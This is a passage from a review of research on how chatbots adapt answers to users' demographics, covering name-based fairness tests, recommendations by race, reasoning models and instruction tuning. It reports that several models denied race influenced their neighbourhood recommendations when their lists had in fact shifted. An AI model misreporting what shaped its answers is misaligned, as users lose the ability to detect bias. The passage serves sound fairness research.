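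Experiments like these show what can go wrong, but not how often. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) addressed this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using 1.1 million real ChatGPT prompts. They define first-person fairness as fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone it assesses, such as a job applicant. They replayed users' first messages with different names stored in the chatbot's memory or the user's custom instructions. ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats at the time.

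GPT-4o then judged whether giving one answer to women and the other to men would express a harmful stereotype. To remove chance differences, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the answers reversed the stereotype from the rate at which they matched it. For example, a user might ask for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picked a meaning at random regardless of the user's name, a quarter of pairs would give the woman education projects and the man engineering projects, another quarter would do the reverse, and the net rate would be zero.

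On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models tested. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. GPT-4o's judgments correlated well with people's for gender (0.86) but poorly for comparisons of Hispanic and White names (0.34), so the results for race are less certain.

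These low rates apply only to names, which change answers less than a stated identity does. The results also illustrate why consistency doesn't excuse bias. GPT-4o mini tended to produce stereotypes on the same tasks whichever of the two ways the name was stored (the rates correlated at 0.94 across 66 tasks), but the rates were about twice as high when the name was in memory.

### The case for adapting to demographics

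One argument for using demographic information begins with the premise that no answer is neutral, because a model that knows nothing about the user must still make assumptions, and these suit some groups better than others. The second premise is that group membership gives some information about what a person needs. Eloundou and colleagues argue that if the aim is to give each user the most useful answer on average, ignoring that information makes answers worse.

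The argument can be made precise. Let p be the probability that an adaptation suits the user, B the benefit if it does and C the cost if it doesn't. Adapting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong film suggestion annoys a user as much as a right one pleases them, a model needs to be more than 50% sure of its guess about the user before acting on it. If protecting a teenager does nine times as much good as mistakenly restricting an adult does harm, it only needs to be more than 10% sure that the user is a teenager. So a guess about age might justify extra safeguards when an equally uncertain guess about race wouldn't justify a different list of films.

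Kantharuban and colleagues offer evidence for the first premise. They sent seven models about 120,000 requests for universities or neighbourhoods in the United States, and used government data to calculate the share of students or residents in the recommended places who belonged to the user's racial group. When a request contained no racial cue, the recommendations were close to those that White users received. White users therefore lost little by leaving out their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get recommendations that matched it. However, this share is only a proxy for how good a recommendation is, since a Black student may care more about fees or the quality of the engineering course.

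The best objection is that an average gain can hide the harm that mistakes do to people who differ from their group. Some of the harm also falls on society rather than the user, so C doesn't include it. Kantharuban and colleagues point to redlining, the practice of denying minority groups housing and services outside certain areas of American cities. A model that guesses where people want to live from their race could reproduce the same pattern of segregation without anyone intending it. Models can also adapt badly when a user does want race considered. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that were home to just 7.8% of the Black residents of the cities tested, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

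### The case for adapting only to stated needs

A more cautious position is that a model should adapt only when the user asks it to or states a need. The argument is that people know their own needs better than a model does, that names and interests are unreliable evidence of identity, and that a model takes a decision away from the user when it adapts to something it has inferred without saying so. For example, "I need somewhere cheap near a subway station" gives the model a reason to change its answer, but "I am Hispanic" may or may not, depending on why the user mentions it.

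Kantharuban and colleagues argue for a version of this view, in which a model would ideally use identity only when the user wants it to and would always say when it had done so. To test the second condition, they asked the model after each set of recommendations whether race had influenced them. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

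| Model | No racial cue | Cue, model denied that race mattered | Cue, model said race mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |

The models acknowledged the influence where it was largest, but the recommendations had also shifted by 3 to 7 points in cases where the models denied it. Some denials may be technically right, because a mention of a community organisation could change the list through its subject or location without the model inferring anyone's race. Either way, users can't reliably detect the influence by asking the chatbot.

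The main objection to relying on stated needs is that people can't state a need they don't know they have. A woman with jaw pain may not suspect a heart problem, and a person with an eating disorder may see extreme dieting as an ordinary goal. In the eating-disorder experiment, the models were least safe when the user disclosed nothing. Relying on stated needs also makes extra work for people whom the default answer doesn't suit.

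### The case for fixed substance and flexible style

A compromise is to let identity affect how a model explains something but not what it says. This assumes that style and substance can be separated, and that a model can tell when an attribute is relevant to the substance. Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. A program finds explicit identity terms in the query, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer.
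2. Another model removes the irrelevant terms, and the chatbot answers the rewritten query.
3. If personalisation is wanted, the chatbot adjusts only the presentation. A final check compares the meaning of the two versions and keeps the neutral one if they differ.

If a user mentions being in high school and then asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, the procedure removes the mention of school and keeps "Jewish males". On the questions about misconceptions, the first two steps reduced Llama's average deviation between identities from 0.89 to 0.15 points, while an instruction to ignore identity reduced it only to 0.73. Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 77%. Accuracy was nearly the same as when the prompt contained no identity. On the safety test, the instruction to ignore identity widened the gaps on average.

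Removing the identity almost guarantees smaller gaps, so the procedure should be judged on whether it keeps an identity that matters. The rewritten queries agreed with human judgment in 98.8% of 500 cases, but nearly all the identities in these benchmarks were irrelevant by design, so a program that always deleted the added sentence would also have done well. The procedure's mistakes included removing "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Medical questions would be a harder test because sex or age often matters in them.

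In the third step, the researchers adapted answers for a high school student and for a person with a doctorate. Simply instructing the model to adapt its style changed the reading level but also widened the accuracy gaps on two of three benchmarks. The version with a final check changed the reading level and kept the gaps small. Style can therefore be at least partly separated from substance, though not just by asking the model to do it.

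The strongest objection to this compromise is that style alone can do harm. Claude's mock-rustic replies would have been insulting even if every fact in them had been correct. Simplifying an answer usually means leaving something out, and exceptions and warnings may be cut first. The procedure also handles only explicit statements of identity, so it leaves dialect and unidiomatic sentences unchanged. For factual questions, the compromise is still the most defensible of the three positions, because it prevents the errors that no user would want, and users can always ask for a simpler explanation.

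### How OpenAI adapts to age

Developers already adapt models to users' age on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter rules for users the company knows or predicts are under 18. The rules cover sexual content, eating disorders and body image, self-harm, graphic violence, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI trained the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Separate safeguards limit some sensitive content, encourage breaks and provide parental controls.

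This policy changes the substance of answers as well as their style, and it doesn't depend on users stating their age. It makes sense if failing to identify a teenager does much more harm than restricting an adult. OpenAI reports that Astra followed the rules better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of a deliberately difficult test, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. The protections for minors were already switched on for the test, so the scores don't measure how often teenagers are mistaken for adults or adults for teenagers. Age is also only a rough guide to some of these dangers. Adults develop eating disorders too, but the stricter threshold for that subject doesn't apply to them.

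## Model size, general capability and reasoning training

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues proposed that general capability and reasoning training could explain why some models adapt more consistently than others. Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and Big-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that earlier language models did badly on, tended to give more similar answers whether the user's attributes came from a profile or a conversation. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was the most consistent of the six models, even though three of the others were more than twice its size. If both explanations are right, this inconsistency should shrink as models improve, even if no one works on it directly.

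### Six models and several possible causes

Zhong and colleagues don't report how strong the correlation with benchmark scores was. With six models, it would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Among the five models without reasoning training, consistency rose in order of size, from Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters). That order would occur by chance once in 120 times. With QwQ-32B included, the rank correlation between size and consistency falls to 0.66, which is not significant for six models.

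The effect of size is also hard to isolate, because the larger models had more training compute and do better on benchmarks, and the six models come from three developers. In this small sample, the choice of developer mattered about as much as a ninefold increase in size. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are almost the same size, differed by 0.025 in consistency ratio, while Llama's 8B and 70B versions differed by 0.027.

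The effect of reasoning training is even harder to isolate because only one model, QwQ-32B, had it, so anything else unusual about that model would look like an effect of reasoning. Its developer built it from Qwen2.5-32B. The natural comparison is therefore the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, which the experiment did not include.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with new users, questions and conversations, and added GPT-5.1. As before, a ratio of 1 means that a user's own conversation matches the profile answers no better than a stranger's. The last column shows how much the answers of a model given profiles varied within a demographic group, as a share of the variation among real members of that group.

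| Model | Ratio, career conversation | Ratio, investment conversation | Variation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.782 | 0.715 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.851 | 0.820 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.886 | 0.850 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.946 | 0.899 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.49 |

In both kinds of conversation, the larger Llama and Qwen models were again more consistent than the smaller ones. This is the best evidence for an effect of size, since models in one family share much of their design and training. But Qwen2.5-72B now ranked above DeepSeek-V3, which is about nine times larger, so size alone doesn't determine the ranking across families.

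QwQ-32B's lead grew, although the researchers needed a separate procedure to extract its answers and could not run their significance test on it. Its lead may also partly reflect greater sensitivity to differences between users. For example, a change of format might move two models' answers by 0.10 each. If pairing a profile with another user's conversation adds 0.01 for the less sensitive model and 0.05 for the more sensitive one, their ratios are 0.10/0.11 = 0.91 and 0.10/0.15 = 0.67, even though the format affects both equally. QwQ-32B's answers varied within groups about as much as real people's, and far more than any other model's. But sensitivity can't fully explain the ranking, because GPT-5.1 had the second-best ratio with the second-smallest variation.

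### Scaling within the Llama and Qwen families

The 2026 experiment also shows what else changed with size.

| Measure | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without information | 0.510 to 0.336 | 0.599 to 0.558 |
| Accuracy with a profile | 0.494 to 0.605 | 0.550 to 0.617 |
| Homogenization rate with a profile | 28.0% to 55.3% | 69.4% to 83.2% |
| Attributes that passed the permutation test | 1 to 6 of 6 | 3 to 6 of 6 |
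| Variation within groups (people = 1) | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
| Distance between groups (people = 1) | 0.52 to 1.03 | 1.40 to 1.46 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger models exploit demographic stereotypes more precisely while their default answers get worse. The larger models did distinguish more between groups, but in both model families their answers also varied more among members of the same group. If they simply replaced each person with a group prototype, those answers should have become more alike. This suggests that the larger models responded more to the whole profile, which can differ in education and occupation even between two 30-year-olds.

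The variation also helps explain Llama-3.1-8B's low homogenization rate. Its answers for a group's members varied only 58% as much as the members' own answers, but they usually clustered some distance from the group's centre. The model therefore had a low rate without preserving the members' individuality.

The weaker defaults could instead reflect how the models handle questions about their opinions, because the prompt without a profile asked for the model's own perspective. Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest default score of all seven models but reached 0.605 with a profile, so it can't have lacked knowledge of what people value. The comparison also covers only two pairs of models, and the researchers call for tests in more model families.

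### Why studies disagree about size

Other studies found a weaker effect of size, or none.

| Study | Property | Relationship with size |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Consistency between profile and conversation | Higher in larger versions of a model |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | Accuracy and homogenization with a profile | Both higher in larger versions |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Overall agreement with annotators | Strong (r = 0.85 among instruction-tuned models) |
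| Occhipinti and colleagues | Conditioning gain | None (r = 0.016) |
| Weeber and colleagues | Answers to different groups and cues | No clear effect |
| *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* | How well a model simulates groups | Llama-3.3-70B did worse than OLMo-2-7B |

These results can all be true because they concern different properties. The conditioning gain is how much closer a model's answers come to a group's real answers once the model is told the group. Suppose a group's average rating of a text is 3.0. A small model rates it 2.0 without the group's identity and 2.2 with it, while a large model rates it 2.6 and 2.8. The large model is closer to the group's average in both conditions, but each model gains 0.2. If many models followed this pattern, size would predict agreement with the group but not the conditioning gain.

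In the 2026 experiment, models with weaker defaults gained more from a profile (r = −0.92), largely because they had more room to improve, so a large gain does not mean that a model is capable.

Many of Weeber and colleagues' questions, such as whether a symptom needs medical care, had answers that should not depend on the user's group. A larger model might detect a cue about the user's group more reliably but also ignore it more often when it is irrelevant, so the two effects could cancel out. Llama-3.3-70B probably did poorly less because of its size than because it tends to put nearly all its probability on one option. Its answers were scored against the spread of real opinions, so it could pick a group's most popular answer and still score badly.

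### How QwQ-32B reached its answers

Zhong and colleagues let QwQ-32B reason freely, then gave it a second prompt that included this reasoning and asked for an answer in a fixed format. The other models answered in that format straight away. In the 2026 version, the format put the chosen option before the reason for it, so only QwQ-32B could work through the user's details before choosing.

The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effects of reasoning training, which changes a model's parameters, from those of written reasoning, which adds text the model can use when it answers. Models without reasoning training can also write out intermediate steps when prompted. The experiment didn't include this, so it can't show whether QwQ-32B's reasoning training was necessary.

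The researchers read QwQ-32B's reasoning and concluded that it repeatedly refers to the user's attributes, whichever format they are given in. But they published only one pair of examples, in which the chief technology officer from Micronesia got different answers about the importance of personal time. With the profile, the model's reasoning covered his age, job, education and country. It included guesses that people often start to put family first at around 33 and that Pacific Island nations value family and community. It went back and forth between options 1 and 2 several times before settling on 1, "of utmost importance".

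When the model had the conversation, its reasoning mentioned his country and education only at the start and never mentioned his age. It reasoned mainly from his career plans and the risk of burnout, and chose option 2, "very important". With the profile, the model had treated the demands of his senior job as a reason to value free time more, but with the conversation, it used them to argue that option 1 seemed "too extreme for someone in a high-responsibility role".

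The two answers are only one point apart, and QwQ-32B answered each prompt once, so another run might have produced matching answers. Even so, the example is poor support for the explanation it was meant to illustrate. Reasoning can make answers more consistent if it leads a model back to the same facts, but it can also widen a difference between formats if the model builds its argument on whatever each format makes prominent.

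The 2026 results show that consistent answers can also follow the user's group closely. QwQ-32B's homogenization rate with a profile, 66.9%, was not among the highest, but its average z-score in the permutation test, 8.09, was the highest of any model. The z-score reflects how clear the effect of the user's group is, rather than how large. QwQ-32B's z-score for education, 13.6, was the highest for any combination of model and attribute.

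The averages don't support Zhong and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning concentrates stereotyping on fewer attributes. Even without education, QwQ-32B's z-scores average about 7.0, while no other model averaged more than 5.43 over all six attributes. The effect of the group was therefore unusually clear for the other attributes too. One possible reason is that the model writes down generalisations about age or nationality and then relies on them, as it did with the profile of the chief technology officer, but nobody has tested whether removing those sentences changes the answer.

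### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some newer models can answer with or without written reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes within the same model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared them in five frontier models. With reasoning on, three models' moral verdicts varied less with demographic details, and no model's varied more. Overall agreement between the models barely changed. On 21 scenarios that divided them, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this increase was not conclusive after a correction for multiple tests.

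This is better evidence that written reasoning has an effect than a comparison between different models, but it concerns a different kind of consistency. Verdicts that vary less with demographics are less sensitive to them, whereas QwQ-32B's answers were consistent across formats but differed greatly between users. Both could be benefits of reasoning if it helps a model judge when an attribute matters, since a moral verdict usually shouldn't depend on someone's race but a prediction of their opinions may reasonably depend on their education.

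The average amount of reasoning also ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. A model that didn't change may have reasoned very little, so the results can't be used to rank models by how much they benefit from reasoning.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning when they mimicked individual survey respondents. Reasoning raised the correlation with the respondents' answers by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, but the change for Ministral 3 (−0.015) was not significant. Reasoning helped most in setups that already worked well. The highest correlation in the experiment was 0.590, from Qwen 3 with reasoning, compared with 0.504 for the same setup without it.

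Reasoning also brought the variation in the models' answers closer to that of real respondents, most clearly for Gemma 4, where the ratio of model to human variation rose from 0.83 to 0.93. This fits QwQ-32B's unusually varied answers and suggests that reasoning can counteract a model's tendency to treat similar people identically. However, predictions took 3 to 21 times as long with reasoning.

### Reasoning as a member of a group

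Two reasoning models differed in how they used demographics in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that reasoning training does not have a uniform effect. The study had the two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, and one non-reasoning model, Mistral-Medium, classify 500 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal while playing 21 personas, each defined by one attribute. Each of the first four rows shows the share of posts that received different labels from personas differing only in that row's attribute.

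| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-Medium | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.8% | 16.6% | 28.0% |
| Age | 17.6% | 17.8% | 45.6% |
| Education | 22.6% | 23.8% | 51.4% |
| Political view | 26.2% | 49.6% | 56.4% |
| Extra posts labelled hate speech by the left-wing persona, compared with the right-wing one | 6 points | 21 points | 6 points |

The two reasoning models were at opposite ends in the first four rows. But disagreement on individual posts includes random variation, and the last row suggests that Qwen3-32B had a lot of it. Its left-wing and right-wing personas differed by only 6 points in how often they chose "hate speech", compared with 21 for Mistral-Medium. Measuring how often the same persona changes its label between runs would show how much of the disagreement is random.

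Yang and colleagues also removed the instruction to think step by step. Most scores fell slightly, and Mistral-Medium's ability to pick out the words that justified its label fell most. Reasoning models can still reason without being told to, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of written reasoning.

The models' written reasoning sometimes caricatured the persona. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B judged a post saying that white South Africans look "corporate" in their swimming costumes. Playing a person without formal education, it wrote "I ain't never been to school much" and called the post offensive. Playing a person with higher education, it wrote about power dynamics and called the post hate speech. Playing a right-wing person, it called the post normal. On two other datasets with labels from real demographic groups, playing a member of a group did not significantly improve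 how well models matched that group's labels, and it often made Qwen3-32B's match worse.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested separately the effects of giving models demographic information and having them reason about it. Nine models predicted whether individual annotators would find a text offensive. In every condition, the model first wrote about the text and estimated how a broad public would see it. In the second condition, it also received the annotator's profile and predicted whether that person's group would be more or less offended than the public. In the third, it wrote out its reasoning before making that prediction.

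| Condition | Accuracy for individuals | Correlation with group ratings | Correlation with all annotators' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.587 | 0.269 | 0.434 |
| Profile | 0.589 | 0.295 | 0.526 |
| Profile and reasoning about it | 0.588 | 0.301 | 0.543 |

Accuracy for individuals hardly changed on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that individual quirks hide the small effects of demographics until ratings are averaged. In their data, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. Most of the improvement came from the profile, although they call explicit reasoning the key to using demographic information. In the last column, the profile added 0.092 and reasoning about it added 0.017.

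Some of the profile's benefit may come simply from varying the prompt. Without a profile, a model sees the same prompt for every annotator and tends to give the same answer. If 40% of annotators find a text offensive and the model always answers "no", the squared error in the predicted share is 0.16. If irrelevant details changed 30% of those answers to "yes" at random, the error would fall to 0.01. Testing placebo profiles, which contain only irrelevant details, would show how much of the improvement comes from this variation. Variation can't explain all of it, because models that reasoned about the profile were better at predicting which groups tend to be more easily offended. They were also better than chance at recognising when a particular text would affect a group differently than usual, though by less than 4 percentage points.

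The study mostly concerns written reasoning, since the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning mode in every model except Qwen3.5-122B. They also trained four of the models, first on reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 5 and then with rewards for correct predictions. Training the models to reason about the demographic profile made their predictions of the average across all annotators much more accurate, with squared error falling from 0.140 to 0.075. It did not help them predict individuals, for whom average accuracy went from 0.575 to 0.565.

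*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from each of five developers. It repeated four political experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge arguments in a way that suits one's party or existing beliefs. No model closely reproduced the human results, and the reasoning models had no common pattern. The models had no persona in the main experiments. Adding demographics in one of the four, or asking non-reasoning models to explain themselves, changed the answers but did not make them match people's.

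One of their measures, relevant to consistency, was how closely a model's opinion of a policy followed its own ratings of the arguments for and against it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did better on this than GPT-4o mini in both experiments that measured it, with correlations of 0.67 against 0.53 in the first and 0.66 against 0.39 in the second. Qwen's reasoning model also did better in the one experiment that allowed a comparison (0.70 against 0.47), but Google's did worse (0.19 against 0.39). The correlations for people were 0.79 and 0.90.

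Reasoning models also declined to answer more often, and four of the five gave too few answers in at least two of the experiments. Some answers may be missing because of the length limit, which the researchers doubled for reasoning models after many failed to finish an answer within the original one. But the share of missing answers also depended on the information in the prompt, so length is unlikely to be the only cause. In a study of demographics, missing answers could distort the comparison if a model declines more often for some groups than others.

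### Separating reasoning training from written reasoning

Switching reasoning on and off measures the effect of writing out steps in a model that already has reasoning training. To measure the effect of the training, researchers need to test the same model before and after it, with and without written reasoning each time. The table shows invented consistency ratios for such an experiment. Lower ratios are better.

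| Model | Answers directly | Reasons in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| After reasoning training | 0.94 | 0.80 |

In this example, written reasoning improves the untrained model's ratio by 0.07, while training improves the ratio for direct answers by only 0.01. Together they improve it by 0.15, which is 0.07 more than the sum of their separate effects. Training would then matter mainly because it makes written reasoning more useful. If the trained model's ratio for direct answers (bottom left) were 0.80 instead, training would have changed how the model uses information about the user even without written reasoning.

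A test of reasoning training should compare two versions of a model that differ only in that training. QwQ-32B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B would be a reasonable start, but they also differ in their other training. A cleaner test would train two copies of one instruction-tuned model on the same mathematics problems for the same length of time, one with written reasoning steps and one without. All versions should get the same two prompts and the same limit on reasoning length, and answer each question several times. Researchers would also need to report sensitivity and accuracy for the individual, since a better ratio could come from stronger stereotypes.

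Researchers could test whether the written reasoning itself makes answers consistent by swapping it between prompts. They could take the reasoning a model wrote about a user's profile and insert it after the same user's conversation, in place of the model's own reasoning there. If the answer then matches the one from the profile, the written reasoning is determining it. They could also insert reasoning about a different user, or an equally long passage on an unrelated subject, to check that the effect depends on the information about the user. Deleting only the generalisations about age or nationality would test whether answers are consistent because the model recalls the user's details or because it applies the same stereotype each time.

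## Instruction tuning and other post-training

Post-training is all the training a developer gives a base model. For a chatbot, it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and continues with training on human preferences between answers. Every stage favours some answers over others, and the people who write or compare those answers don't represent every group equally. Post-training could therefore change a model's default answers and how it responds to a user's attributes.

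### What a matched pair controls

The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model differ only in the later training, so comparing them gives much better evidence of that training's effects than comparing models from different developers.

Occhipinti and colleagues gave the tuned models prompts in chat format, with markers around each turn, and gave the base models the same words as plain text, so the markers could explain some of the difference between them. Developers usually put a model through several stages of post-training before release, and comparing a base model with its tuned version can't show which stage mattered.

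Tuned models also concentrate their probability on fewer answers. On a scale where 0 means that one option has all the probability and 1 means that all options are equally likely, the base models averaged 0.919 and the tuned models 0.274. An almost flat prediction has an advantage when people disagree. Suppose four people rate a text 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model that gives each of the five possible ratings a probability of 20%, regardless of the text, is closer to these ratings (an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.5 points) than a model that is certain of a 2 (1 point).

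### Naming the group helps base models but not tuned ones

Occhipinti and colleagues used 43,402 ratings in which 971 annotators judged how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were. They tested 23 open models from five families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model rated every text without a profile and with profiles that gave one or two of the annotator's attributes (gender, age, race and education).

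For each text, they compared the model's probabilities for the five ratings, p, with the ratings that members of the group had actually given, q:

s(p, q) = 1 − EMD(p, q) / 4

The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so s ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The conditioning gain is s with the profile minus s without it, both measured against the same group's ratings. Multiplying the gain by 4 converts it into points on the rating scale.

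Naming the group improved the match in 10 of the 11 base models, by an average of 0.014, or about 0.06 points. Among the 12 tuned models, the match improved in five, stayed the same in two and worsened in five, and the average gain was close to zero.

The researchers used a second measure, mode accuracy, to check whether the base models had gained only because their predictions were so flat. Mode accuracy ignores how the probability is spread and counts a prediction as correct only if the model's most probable rating is also the group's most common one. By this measure, the base models' average gain was larger, at 0.032 (about 3 more correct texts in every 100), and was still positive in 10 of 11 models. The tuned models' average gain stayed near zero.

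That average combines opposite effects on different groups. In tuned models, profiles improved the match for White annotators, men and people with a high school education or a college degree, but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators, women and people with a graduate degree. In base models, profiles improved the match on average for every group.

The losses were mostly in the offensiveness ratings. Telling a tuned model that it was a Black annotator lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.074, which means its predictions were about 0.3 points further from their ratings. The loss was 0.035 for Asian annotators and for women, and 0.087 for Black women. For intimacy, only the Black profile had a reliable negative effect (−0.018), and for politeness no minority profile did.

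Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups. That fits the results for race well but those for education poorly, since people with a high school education gained and those with graduate degrees lost. The gain for people with a college degree disappeared when measured by mode accuracy. With an interview format, in which the model states the profile as its own, the average effect in tuned models was negative for all 16 groups, so even the gains for White annotators and men depended on the prompt's wording. The interview format hardly changed the base models' gains.

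### Ratings that move too far or in the wrong direction

An accurate profile would shift a model's average rating by as much as the group's average differs from that of all annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the Black profile raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average (+0.003), yet the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails 0.027 less polite than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings by 0.029. The best-guess objection doesn't apply here, because the models were predicting the group's own ratings rather than an individual's.

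Exaggeration alone doesn't explain why the match with Black annotators got worse. If a model's default rating equalled the overall average, it would start 0.052 too low for Black annotators, and raising it by 0.080 would bring it closer, to 0.028 too high. The profile worsens the match if the default is already about right for Black annotators or too high, or if the profile raises the ratings of the wrong comments. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became, with a correlation of −0.93 across models and profiles.

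The base models' gains have a similar explanation. Without a profile, these models rated comments as too offensive, and most profiles lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to nearly everyone's. Their politeness ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so profiles that raised them helped. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

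Subtracting the shift for one group from the shift for another removes this general movement. The table does so for the published averages.

| Difference in average rating | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
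| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

The base models came very close to the real racial difference for offensiveness, while the tuned models exaggerated it by half. The tuned models were closer for intimacy, and both kinds got the direction of the difference wrong for politeness. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make profiles less helpful, especially for offensiveness, but the base models aren't consistently more accurate about how groups differ.

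### Failures that were already in the base model

Two other comparisons of base and tuned models found problems that existed before post-training. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) asked eight models to predict how groups of Americans had answered Pew Research Center surveys. Each group was described by one attribute or by a combination of two or three, such as "Black" and "Republican".

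Among real respondents, the effects of two attributes roughly add up. If Black respondents were 5 points above the national average on some question and Republicans were 10 points below it, Black Republicans would be about 5 points below it. The models behaved more as if they used only one of the two attributes. In 75% to 81% of cases, the error for a pair of attributes was more similar to the error for one of them than to the sum of both errors. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78%. In simulations, it was 40% for a model that added the attributes perfectly and 84% for a model that used only one.

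The models tended to drop race and religion, although these had the strongest effects on real opinions. To find out when this began, Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran three versions of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model in chat format. This separates the effects of training and format, which an ordinary matched pair of base and tuned models does not. The first row shows how much less often the base model kept an attribute than its influence on real opinions would justify.

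| Percentage points | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | −10.8 | −5.3 |
| Change after tuning, same prompt | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Further change from chat format | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Neither tuning nor the chat format made a detectable difference, and a partial repeat with Mistral 7B gave the same result for tuning. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least 5.9 points for race and 2.7 for religion, so tuning might still have a moderate effect, but it did not cause most of the problem in these two models.

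This seems to conflict with Occhipinti and colleagues, who identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the uneven effects, but the experiments measure different failures. A model can give race too little weight when a profile also mentions party or income, and still change its answers too much when the profile mentions only race. Base training could cause the first failure, and instruction tuning could cause the second.

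Studies conflict more directly over whether models combine attributes at all. In Occhipinti and colleagues' offensiveness task, the profile of a Black woman raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.104, close to the sum of the separate shifts for Black annotators and women (0.119). If the models had used only one attribute at a time, the shift should have been between 0.039 and 0.080. Models may therefore use both attributes when they rate a text from someone's perspective, but not when they predict a survey result. The two teams also measured different quantities, and the combined shifts for intimacy and politeness were not as close to the sum of the separate shifts.

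Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared base and tuned versions of three small models on questions about 20 occupations. The questions included a line about the user, such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer". To estimate how expert a model took the user to be, they subtracted its average activations for statements by beginners from its average activations for statements of expertise, then measured how far its activations for each question lay in the resulting direction. Pushing the activations further in this direction made the answers harder to read, which suggests that the direction affects how the models write.

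Tuning generally raised these expertise scores but mostly left the groups in the same order. The reading level of the answers changed more. The gaps between adults and children and between people with and without a college education grew, and the models began giving simpler answers to users who said their income was low. Gaps by race and gender stayed about the same. Adapting an explanation for a child is usually helpful, but a developer with a low income doesn't need a simpler answer about code. Tuning can therefore teach a model both useful adaptation and an unjustified stereotype. These results are for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and newer ones may differ.

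### Why small differences in reward grow

Training on preferences can turn a slight majority view into an almost universal answer, and a standard formula shows why. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from where it started. For a given prompt, the training maximises

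E[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ and π are the model's answer probabilities before and after training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart π₀ and π are. A larger β means a weaker penalty.
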